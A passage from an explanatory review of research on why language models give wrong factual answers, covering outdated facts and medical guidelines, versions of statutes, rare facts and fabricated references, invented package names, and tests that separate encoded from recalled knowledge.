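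The change came after the training data, so the probe must be responding to something that tends to accompany change, perhaps several competing names. When Elbadry and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction associated with change, the outdated name became less likely in all five models, while the current holder's score rose or stayed about the same. Similar shifts occurred with correct answers and confabulations, so they concluded that the direction reflects competition between holders rather than staleness itself. Removing that direction changed none of the 300 Llama-2 answers they tested, so the model doesn't seem to use this information when it answers.

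They also argue that methods based on uncertainty or correctness must miss changed facts, because the signals for uncertainty, correctness and change lie in nearly perpendicular directions. The cosine between the probe directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 or −1 if they are parallel, was at most 0.14 in absolute value. But when they defined each direction as the difference between the average activations of two groups, the overlap between change and the other two signals reached 0.60. They attribute this to other features, such as unfamiliar names, that affect the averages. The claimed independence therefore depends partly on the method used to find the directions.

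Another probe separated older-holder answers from confabulations with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. If this result holds up, software could tell outdated answers from invented ones, even though both just look like wrong names to the user. But Qwen-2.5 gave only 18 older-holder answers, so its result is especially uncertain.

All six models are small and old by the standards of 2026. No one has tested whether frontier models have similar signals, and outsiders can't check the closed ones because their developers don't release activations.

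Newer models still get changed facts wrong. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, on facts that had changed after 16 February 2026. Without search, it got 24 of 103 open questions right, presumably through inference and luck.

Walters and colleagues also examined how old and new answers ranked against each other inside three open models. They gave each model a statement naming a footballer's old club and, in one version of the prompt, a current Wikipedia page naming the new one. When Qwen3-8B had the page but still answered wrongly, the new club initially ranked higher in the upper layers, but the old club ranked higher in the last few. Because the prompt itself asserted the old club, the experiment doesn't show how strongly memory alone would favour it.

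### When a new medical guideline replaces an old one

The same kind of timeline applies to medical guidelines, which have versions rather than holders. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, found that models often give outdated answers to medical questions when the evidence has changed. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, asked models about both the new and the old advice.

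The researchers began with about 23,000 papers and used a language model to link successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic. The model then looked for recommendations that had changed substantially, and another model checked that both versions concerned the same patients and the same decision. In one case, the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity revised its 2022 criteria for diagnosing obesity. The 2024 version requires, in addition to body mass index, a waist measurement, a direct measurement of body fat or something similar.

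TempoMed-Bench is a set of 721 multiple-choice questions. Each describes a patient and asks what a named guideline from a given year recommends. The five options are the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible but wrong answers, and "I don't know". The researchers asked each question with the options in three different orders, because some models favour certain positions.

GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. It chose one of the other two treatments 2.9% of the time and "I don't know" 2.5%, and 8.9% of its replies were unusable. Excluding the unusable replies and the "I don't know" answers, its accuracy was about 80%. GPT-4.1 scored almost the same as GPT-5, while GPT-4o chose "I don't know" 37% of the time.

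When GPT-5 chose a wrong treatment, it chose the outdated one in 84% of cases, compared with the 33% expected if it had picked at random among the three wrong treatments. The share was 64% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for Gemma-3-4B. The stronger model made fewer errors, and a larger share of them were real recommendations that had been superseded. This fits the idea that a model must know a subject fairly well before it can give outdated answers.

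Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line from older to newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text, which matches the gradual decline in knowledge of recent news. But a sudden drop would be hard to see with so few questions. They cover guidelines from 19 different years, with an average of only about 38 questions per year, and GPT-5's reported cutoff of September 2024 leaves little more than the guidelines of 2025 and 2026 after it.

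### Right answer, wrong year

To test historical knowledge, Guan and colleagues changed the year in each question to the year of the older guideline, which made the outdated option correct. Depending on the model, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of what it was on the current guidelines. GPT-5 got 38% of the historical questions right.

One suggested explanation is that models may forget older medical knowledge during training. A model may instead remember both recommendations but give too little weight to the date. The year had some effect on GPT-5, which chose the old recommendation about 15% of the time when the question named the new guideline's year and 38% of the time when it named the old one's. These results don't show whether GPT-5 could have recalled the old recommendation if asked in another way.

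In a further test, models had to say for each year from 2000 to 2026 whether they agreed with the old recommendation and with the new one, according to the latest guideline at the time. A model that dated the change correctly should agree with the old recommendation up to that point and with the new one afterwards. GPT-5 showed this pattern for only 3.6% of the changes tested and GPT-4.1 for 1.8%. In 78% of cases GPT-5's answers switched back and forth irregularly, and in 13% it favoured the new recommendation for every year.

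This test is very strict, because a model must get 54 yes-or-no answers right for each change. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting each answer right would get all 54 right only about 6% of the time. The expected answers are also doubtful for the earliest years. If a society issued its first guideline in 2012, a question about what its guideline recommended in 2000 has no correct answer. The results are still good evidence that models don't reliably match advice to dates, but they don't mean that GPT-5 lacks information about 96% of the changes.

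### What multiple-choice questions can show

The multiple-choice format makes changed facts easier to study because each wrong option has a known meaning. Researchers don't have to decide whether a free-text answer matches an old guideline, and they can compare how often different models choose the outdated treatment.

It is less useful for estimating what would happen in an ordinary conversation. As with Qian and colleagues' economic questions, the model only has to recognise the right answer. Guessing blindly among the four treatments would be right a quarter of the time, which keeps accuracy from falling to zero after the cutoff. A model whose training data includes a promising drug trial may also correctly predict that the next guideline will recommend the drug. The question also names the organisation and the year, while a patient asking about treatment would probably mention neither.

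Because the questions are multiple choice, a model can't invent a treatment of its own. It can only pick one that another model invented as a wrong option, so the benchmark is a poor test of confabulation. A model that is guessing may also pick the outdated option because it was once real medical advice and is more plausible than the invented ones. The 84% share for GPT-5 is therefore an upper estimate of how often stale knowledge caused its wrong choices. Asking the same questions without options would help to separate stale knowledge from plausible guessing.

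### Which version of the law?

Lawyers often need the old version of a rule, because a case usually depends on the law in force when the events took place. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) used open questions to test whether models choose the right version of German statutes. A language model drafted 697 questions with answers, of which two senior law students and a qualified lawyer accepted 312.

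Of these, 115 depend on amendments made after November 2024, too late to appear in the training data of the two models tested. In one, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to the termination of his lease. Until the end of 2024, the law required a signed letter. Since January 2025 an email has been enough, so a model that applies the old rule will wrongly reject the objection.

The other 197 questions require an older version of the law. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. That was unlawful then, but an amendment in August 2017 allowed it. Some questions combine several provisions. In one of these, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The law then capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, while the current cap of €1.5 million would cover the full loss.

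Prior and colleagues compared answers from memory with three remedies. The first was ordinary web search. The other two took the date of the events from the question, discarded every version of the law not in force on that date, and gave the model the relevant provisions from what remained. One of these found the provisions by comparing the meaning of the question with the text of the law, and the other had the model choose them from the statute's table of contents. The table gives the share of answers with a fully correct conclusion, excluding questions that combine several provisions.

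| Law needed | Model | Memory only | Web search | Provisions filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amended after cutoff | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Amended after cutoff | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| Older version | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Older version | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| Older version | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

ChatGPT-5.1's 40% probably includes a good number of conclusions that were right by luck, because many questions have only two possible conclusions and none of its answers from memory had fully correct legal reasoning. A model that applied the old law perfectly would do worse than a coin toss, because the experts rejected questions where the old and new law led to the same result.

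Refusals also complicate the comparison. The prompt required models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to refuse if these were insufficient, even in the condition where they received no texts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 of the 115 questions about recent amendments, and ChatGPT-5.1 refused none. A language model graded the answers, but its scores agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample of 192 (Cohen's kappa 0.75).

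The researchers also looked for recency bias, a tendency to apply newer law when an older version governs the case. They split the questions that need an older version into two groups at October 2014. With web search, models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher on the more recent group, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without web search, or with date filtering, the differences were small and not statistically significant. Prior and colleagues call this evidence mixed and suspect that search engines favour current versions of statutes. Models may also have scored lower on older cases because fewer pages about the old law are online, so the lower scores don't prove that the models applied newer law.

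Date filtering worked best for every model in the table, and accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed the filter in a test on some of the questions. However, the system found the date by searching the question for a recognisable pattern, and every test question was written to contain one. If a tenant wrote only that he objected "just before Christmas", someone would first have to ask him for the year.

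## Why do errors gather in specialist and little-documented subjects?

Models make mistakes even about facts that may stay the same for decades, such as the length of a small river or a clause in a state's tenancy act. The usual explanation is that few training documents mention them. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) tested this by counting those documents.

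### Counting documents about Dante

One of their examples is the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" Software can't easily find every document that states the answer, so the researchers counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To do this, they used an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database. They ran it on 2.1 terabytes of training text and on two public sets of questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, then looked up how many documents mentioned both the subject and the answer of each question.

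The count of relevant documents is only approximate. The researchers read one of the counted documents for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Accuracy still rose strongly with the count. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

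Counting only the documents about the subject, or only those that mention the answer, predicted accuracy less well. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times, these counts had no relation to accuracy. So a model may not learn a famous poet's birthplace even from thousands of pages about him if hardly any name the city.

To test whether questions about rare facts are just harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered Natural Questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so these questions aren't unusually confusing. But the comparison can't show that the facts are equally easy to remember, because the people were reading.

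A retraining experiment gives better evidence of cause. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the web collection C4. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions that originally had only a few. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also had less training and was slightly worse overall, but that probably explains only a small part of the drop.

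Adding more text of the same kind may not help much with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues ranked TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five training collections, and the rankings were nearly the same (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). Another web collection would mostly add text about things the existing ones already cover well. This may also be why models from different companies tend to be weak on the same subjects.

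The researchers also estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. BLOOM's accuracy on these questions rose linearly with the logarithm of its size, and extending that trend to the human level gave more than 10¹⁸ parameters. That is almost seven orders of magnitude larger than the largest BLOOM model, so the estimate is more useful as a sign of how slowly accuracy improved with size than as a forecast.

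Badhe and colleagues point out that a model that has learned little about a fact can often lower its training penalty by predicting something common, for instance that a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. Rare names are also at a disadvantage because the software that prepares the text splits them into more tokens than common words.

### Ten references on each of 24 topics

Most developers of leading models don't release their training text, so outsiders can't count its documents on a given topic. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) instead counted works on each topic in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly literature. They chose 24 topics, from energy (8.6 million works) to school dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works). They asked 38 models for ten references on each topic and used an automatic service, SourceVerify, to check the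 resulting 8,913 references.

SourceVerify searches for each reference in several indexes and compares the details. A detail scores 1 if it matches, −1 if it contradicts the real record and 0 if the service can't confirm it, with values in between for partial matches. The title and the identifier each have a weight of 0.25, the authors 0.20, and the year and the journal or publisher 0.15 each. Missing details don't count. A reference with the right title, authors and journal, the wrong year and no identifier therefore scores

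(0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) ÷ 0.75 = 0.60.

Each reference has an authenticity score, which can't fall below 0. A language model then scored the cited work's relevance to the topic as 1 (relevant), 0.5 (partly relevant) or 0 (irrelevant). The quality of a reference is its authenticity multiplied by its relevance.

Using 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the researchers fitted this formula:

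quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the size of the model, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, as it did for the probes in the previous section. The paper doesn't state the unit of P, but it must be billions of parameters, because using the full number of parameters would give even the smallest model a nearly perfect score.

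For a model with 405 billion parameters and the topic of climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, the sum in brackets is 3.86 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 1.47, so the predicted quality is σ(1.47) = 0.81. The table gives the predictions for two other sizes and for the rarest topic.

| Model size | Climate change (1,200,000 works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
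| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |

Under the formula, having a tenth as many works on a topic lowers the sum by 0.46, and doubling the model's size raises it by almost as much. These figures may understate how much rarity matters, because a topic with ten times as many works also contains more separate facts, so the training text doesn't repeat each fact ten times as often.

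The formula has a theoretical motivation. A model seems to store more concepts than it has separate directions in its activations, so the concepts overlap, which researchers call superposition. When the model recalls one concept, the others interfere. Smith and colleagues assume that a concept's signal grows as a power of how often it appears in the training text, and that the interference shrinks as a power of the model's size. The logarithm of the signal-to-interference ratio is then a weighted sum of the logarithms of frequency and model size, like the sum in the formula. They couldn't test these assumptions separately, and they acknowledge that other formulas might fit the data too.

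### From recycled surnames to real papers

The lowest-scoring models fill in a reference template with repeated titles and names. SourceVerify could verify 22 of the 215 references produced by Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the test. Eight of that model's nine references on political science were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B's 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames, and an author called Smith appeared under all 24 topics.

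In the middle of the curve, models often name a real paper but get some of its details wrong. As the Llama models grew from 8 to 70 to 405 billion parameters, the share of fully verified references rose from 30% to 63% to 72%. The share that SourceVerify couldn't verify at all fell from 42% to 18% to 13%. Larger models also recalled lesser-known papers. The median correctly recalled reference had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter model and 806 for the largest.

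Scores improve more slowly among the top models. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.85. These scores reflect whether references are on topic as well as whether their details are accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 had an authenticity score of 0.92, so it lost more of its overall score through off-topic references than through false details.

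The same problem affects the rarest topic, rural dropout prevention. A model that lists ten real papers about school dropout in general may lose half its score for relevance without inventing anything. Across the 24 topics, scores correlated positively with the number of works on the topic in 37 of the 38 models, with a median correlation of 0.55. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed almost no correlation (0.02), although it scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention.

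### How much does the formula explain?

For the 16 models, the formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality (R² = 0.60). Model size alone accounts for 42%, and the number of works adds 18%. Smith and colleagues report 74% to 94% within single families of models. Those figures come from fitting straight lines to the average scores of only three to six models, which is much easier than fitting 384 combinations of model and topic. Training also makes a difference, as Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45, although they are the same size.

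The study is observational, so it can't show that more text about a topic would have improved the scores. The rare topics were also narrower than the common ones. A model asked for ten papers on health can give the ones it reproduces most accurately out of millions, but it has few to draw on for rural dropout prevention. A test that asked about one particular paper from each field might find a smaller difference between fields.

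Smith co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it, so the other four authors checked the service without using his ratings. It agreed with human reviewers on 94.4% of 301 ratings and never accepted an invented reference. In all 17 disagreements, it failed to confirm a real paper whose reference contained at least one mistake. If such papers are harder to find when the topic is obscure, the study slightly overstates the effect of rarity.

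### Are some fields harder than others?

Rarity alone could explain why models do badly in specialist fields. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) compared twenty subjects by asking GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each and checking the 100 records by hand. Of these, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 were invented. Another invented record, from outside this sample, was for a paper on a method of customer analysis and combined authors, part of a title and a journal from different real publications.

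GPT-4.1 did best on vision transformers and diffusion models, which are widely used in image software, and worst on graph transformers and LoRA, a way of adjusting models that takes little computation. But with only five records per subject, one or two famous papers can decide the order. All twenty subjects also belong to computer science. Niimi attributes the differences to how many landmark papers each subject has. Among records of papers that existed, those for more-cited papers were closer to the real records (r = 0.75 on a logarithmic scale), and above about 1,200 citations they were nearly exact. The study is therefore good evidence that a paper's fame affects accuracy, but it provides little evidence about differences between fields.

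Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, asked GPT-5 and two small open models to write about 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. Software broke each text into about 30 claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The researchers sorted the subjects in each field into three tiers by popularity, each with a third of the field's Wikipedia page views in 2024. Between the most popular tier and the least popular, the share of GPT-5's claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 74% to 50% for rivers, from 88% to 63% for disasters and from 77% to 63% for cars.

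Obscurity within a tier varies by field. People view car pages far more than river pages, so a car in the lowest tier may have more readers than a river in the middle one. Dividing the views in each lowest tier by the approximate number of pages gives a rough comparison.

| Field, least popular tier | Average views per page in 2024 | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | about 500 | 25% | 27% | 50% |
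| Natural disasters | about 6,000 | 43% | 42% | 63% |
| Car models | at least 16,000 | 32% | 35% | 63% |

Rivers had the fewest page views and the lowest scores, as expected if rarity causes errors. But the two small models did better on disasters than on cars, even though the disaster pages had less than half as many views. GPT-5 did equally well on both. The subject itself therefore seems to make some difference, at least for small models, unless page views are a poor measure of how much training text there is.

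The difference may come from what people write about each field. Two claims in GPT-5's texts were that a hurricane brought heavy rainfall and that a tropical storm brought gusty winds, which would be true of most storms. A text about a car is more likely to include engine sizes and production years. A model could therefore score higher on disasters without knowing more about them.

*Head-to-Tail* (2023), an older test, has the same problem with tiers. Even for the most popular subjects in the academic field, GPT-4 answered only 16% of questions correctly. The best-known item in an academic database may still be obscure compared with a film star. Rarity on the public web also doesn't easily explain why different laboratories' models lead in different fields on another test, AA-Omniscience.

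### The right act and the wrong section

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found error rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2 on questions about American federal court cases. These models are old, and a single error rate doesn't show what kinds of errors a model made. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) separates several kinds. A model may invent a source, such as Article 1300 of a civil code that has only 1,260 articles. With real sources, it may misstate an article's content, cite the wrong paragraph of the right article, or let a local regulation override a higher-ranking statute.

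In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) studied how language models' legal errors vary with location. They took 100 situations from an online forum for legal advice, such as a landlord who hasn't returned a deposit after 45 days, and removed anything that revealed where they had happened. They then told three models from late 2024 that each situation had occurred in Los Angeles, London or Sydney, and asked for the relevant law, the exact section and a summary. Two lawyers compared the summaries with the text of the law.

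The models made errors in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney, including minor errors such as citing a neighbouring subsection. The rates for major errors alone were 24%, 37% and 46%. The models named a nonexistent law in only 0.5% of answers. Nearly all the errors were nonexistent sections of real laws or summaries that didn't match the section cited.

Differences in the questions can't explain these gaps, because the situations were the same in all three cities. Curran and colleagues suggest that the web contains more text about the law of California, which has 39 million people, than about the law of New South Wales, which has 8 million. Californian law is also concentrated in a few large codes. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London, so each Californian law may appear more often in the training text.

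Of the Sydney answers that cited the Fair Work Act, which applies throughout Australia, 39% were wrong. All 32 answers that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales were wrong. Some of this difference is probably due to tenancy law itself rather than to the rarity of text about the state act, because housing questions also had the highest error rate in Los Angeles (55%) and London (61%).

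For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every statute and court decision that models cited in their exam answers. The error rate was 14.8% for statutes and 66.9% for court decisions. Rarity could well explain the difference, because courts issue many decisions and most texts quote only a few of them. The models cited the fewest sources in criminal procedure, where 41.4% of citations were wrong, the highest rate of any subject.

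Rarity in the training data can't fully explain legal errors, though. Research cited in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found error rates of 17% to 33% in commercial research tools that fetch legal documents for the model to read.

### Rare diseases and common ones

There is less evidence from medicine, except on outdated guidelines. Badhe and colleagues cite a study, MIMIC-RD, in which open models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant signs and symptoms.

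The models may still have learned about the diseases. Suppose a rare disease affects one person in 100,000 and always causes a certain set of symptoms. A common disease affects one person in 100 and causes the same symptoms in 1% of its patients. Among people with these symptoms, ten have the common disease for every one who has the rare disease. A model that always chose the common disease would be right about 91% of the time and would miss every rare case. Giving the same model the rare disease's name and asking for a description would help show whether it lacked the knowledge or had assigned the disease a low probability.

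### Packages that don't exist

Programmers often build on packages, pieces of shared code that they install by name from a public registry. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. This is a security risk because an attacker can publish malware under the invented name, and programmers who follow the model's recommendation may install it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five recent models about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the package names in their answers against the registries for Python and JavaScript.

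The models in the new test made up between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names. In a 2024 study with the same questions, the averages were 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test, made up 4.8%, which is close to the rates for the commercial models.

All five models invented Python packages more often than JavaScript ones, at rates of 4.4% to 6.0% for Python and 1.7% to 2.9% for JavaScript. The 2024 study found the opposite. The relative amount of text about the two languages is unlikely to have reversed in two years, so rarity is a doubtful explanation for the difference.

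Naming conventions may contribute. A Python package can have one name for installation and another for use in code, as with PyYAML, which programmers load as "yaml". An earlier version of the study counted some of these second names as inventions. Churilov later stopped doing so where the code was correct, but still counts a name if it appears in the model's installation instructions and no package of that name exists. A model that confuses the two names would then make a real error, even about a package it otherwise describes correctly.

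All five models invented the same 104 package names. By contrast, a model asked for the obscure birthday in the first section gave a new date each time. Package names tend to follow patterns, so different models can arrive at the same plausible guess. A shared invented name is also more useful to an attacker, who can register it and reach users of several models.

These rates depend considerably on the method of checking. Every model's rate fell by about a fifth when Churilov used the live registries instead of old package lists and corrected the treatment of names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar problem with modules that come with Python and so don't need a registry entry. Counting these modules as invented packages raised the average rate for eight models from 24.7% to 32.3%.

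### Namesakes, local rules and everyday words

Obscure things often share names with other things. English Wikipedia has articles on eight Colorado Rivers, and Braslavski and colleagues counted 3,293 ambiguous names among its river articles, compared with 194 for disasters and 169 for cars. A model may give the correct length of one river when asked about another with the same name. Similar names can cause mix-ups even among well-known subjects. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 could confuse highly cited papers if their titles and authors were similar.

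Local rules create a similar difficulty. If most web pages about rental deposits describe a large state's rules, a model may give those rules to a tenant in a small state, where they don't apply. Curran and colleagues compared each summary only with the section that the model cited, so their results don't show how many of the Sydney errors were Californian or English rules. Checking wrong answers against the law of larger jurisdictions would show how often this happens.

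Models can also confuse different versions of the same text. In one answer about Los Angeles, a model correctly stated that a landlord has 21 days to return a deposit, but cited subsection (g)(1), although the lawyers found the rule in (h)(1). If a legislature inserts a new subsection, the later ones move down a letter while older web pages keep the old reference. Software libraries have the same problem, because a function may exist in one version and not in the next. Churilov's test checks only package names, so it can't detect code written for the wrong version.

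Paywalls could make a subject rare in the training text even if specialists have written a lot about it. Smith and colleagues count paywalled and free works alike, so two topics with the same number of works may differ greatly in how much text a developer could collect. Their test would probably miss much of this effect, since the title, authors and year of a paywalled paper are usually free to read. A model could then cite the paper correctly without having learned its contents. A better test would compare a model's answers about the findings of free and paywalled papers with similar numbers of citations.

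Specialist terms can also have a different everyday meaning. In contract law, for example, "consideration" is what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that people without a lawyer often describe their cases in everyday language or rely on popular misconceptions, and that this plausibly leads to more errors. In the worst case, a model would base its answer on the user's mistaken idea of the law. This remains untested. Curran and colleagues rewrote the forum posts in a neutral style, so their error rates may understate the errors for people who describe their problems in their own words.

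Finally, the sources on an obscure subject may disagree. *Blind Men and the Elephant*, from 2026, describes a test of 32 models on 1,094 questions about little-documented facts for which reliable sources give two different accounts. The best model gave both accounts for only 52.4% of the questions and just one for nearly all the rest. Models tended to favour the account that appeared more often in the training text, and were more likely to give both if the less common one also appeared fairly often. A test that accepts only one of the accounts would mark some of these answers wrong.

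## Was the fact never learned, or learned and not recalled?

A wrong answer looks the same whether a model never learned a fact or learned it and failed to recall it. Even a repeated wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) points out that if the software always picks the most likely token, the correct answer may still have a small probability and appear in a few of many random samples. Sometimes the model answers correctly, but the grader doesn't accept the wording. In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) allowed models to answer only in standard, unambiguous forms. On 19,137 general-knowledge questions, this raised Llama-3.1-70B's F1 score, a measure of agreement with the reference answers, from 32.3% to 46.0%. Part of the gain may have come from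 the restriction ruling out many wrong answers.

### Ten questions about a bassist

Calderon and colleagues at Google Research built a test called WikiProfile to separate facts a model never learned from facts it learned but fails to recall. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. One fact comes from the article on the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of Friends Again formed in 1985 with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

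Two of the questions test encoding. A model that has stored the fact should be able to reproduce it in a context like the one where it learned it. One question gives the model the opening of the article up to the words "along with bassist" and has it continue the sentence. The other gives it the same passage and asks for the bassist's name, because a chat model might continue the text in some other plausible way.

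Four questions test recall without giving the model the passage. Two ask which bassist formed Love and Money with the three musicians, one in the article's wording and one in everyday language. The other two reverse the question and ask which band Paterson formed with them. The last four test recognition by repeating these questions with answer options. For the reversed question, the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue.

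The researchers put all ten questions to 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without thinking, which means reasoning in writing before the answer. They collected eight answers each time, about 4.5 million in total, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade them. The grade for a question is

g = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers).

A model passes a question if g, the share of its answers that are correct, is above 0.5. Partly correct and evasive answers don't count as correct. The model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions without thinking, and knows the fact if it passes all four recall questions. Suppose a model completes the sentence correctly seven times out of eight and passes both direct questions, but names Love and Money in only three of eight answers to a reversed question, a grade of 0.375. It encodes the fact but doesn't know it.

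Calderon and colleagues call this method knowledge profiling. It sorts each fact into one of five profiles, shown here with their shares for four of the models.

| Profile | Test results | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | encoded, known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
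| Recall failure | encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | not encoded, known with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

"Inference without encoding" covers answers that a model worked out or guessed from other facts. Some of these answers may also be stored in the weights, even though the encoding questions did not bring them out.

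### How large is the recall problem?

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all facts despite having encoded them. With thinking, those figures fell to 11% and 12%. So most of the two models' failures on this test were on facts they had encoded.

However, the definitions exaggerate the difference, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes four out of four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would be counted as encoding 99% of the facts but knowing only 66%, even though every question was equally hard for it. Questions about the same fact aren't independent, so the real distortion is probably smaller.

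The direct questions alone are a fairer test. GPT-5 passed both of them for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and failed at least one for about 17%, roughly half the failure rate when the reversed questions are included. The recall problem is therefore real, but its size depends on how much one expects of a model that "knows" a fact. Changing the wording made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons. Encoding also stayed close to its ceiling for the leading models when the researchers required nearly every answer to be correct.

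Calderon and colleagues argue that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily get better at recalling them. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of all facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But the larger model had stored far more facts that it could fail to recall. Direct recall of encoded facts rose from about 6% to 47%, so recall also improved with size in this family.

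Rare facts lagged behind popular ones much more in recall than in encoding. The rare facts came from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and the popular ones from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Out of 100 rare facts, it failed to encode about 5 or 6, and encoded but couldn't directly recall about 35.

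The model failed to encode rare facts eleven times as often as popular ones, and failed to recall them 2.4 times as often. The encoding gap between rare and popular facts was much wider for smaller models such as Gemma 3 4B.

### Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?

Reversed questions cause many of the recall failures. For 40% to 50% of the facts counted as unknown, the larger models failed only the reversed questions.

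Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, described this effect using celebrities and their parents. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not answer when asked who Pfeiffer's son was. It named a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities. When asked for the child in the pairs it had got right, it succeeded in only 33% of cases, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success. Developers may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private people, but Llama models without such training showed the same gap.

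The researchers also trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 different wordings. The model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. In a similar test, the training text put the name first. When the model was then given the description, it rated the correct name no more probable than a random one. Models could easily reverse a statement that was in the prompt, though.

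*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model that has learned a fact in one order can fail to produce it in the other, even after training on trillions of tokens, because many rare facts may never appear in both orders.

Calderon and colleagues interpret the effect as a failure of recall, in which the models have learned the connection in both directions but can't always produce the answer. When the questions came with answer options, nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

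The answer options weaken this argument. Once "Love and Money" appears on the list, the model can check whether Paterson was that band's bassist, which is the order in which it learned the fact from the article. It can therefore choose correctly without having stored any link from Paterson to the band.

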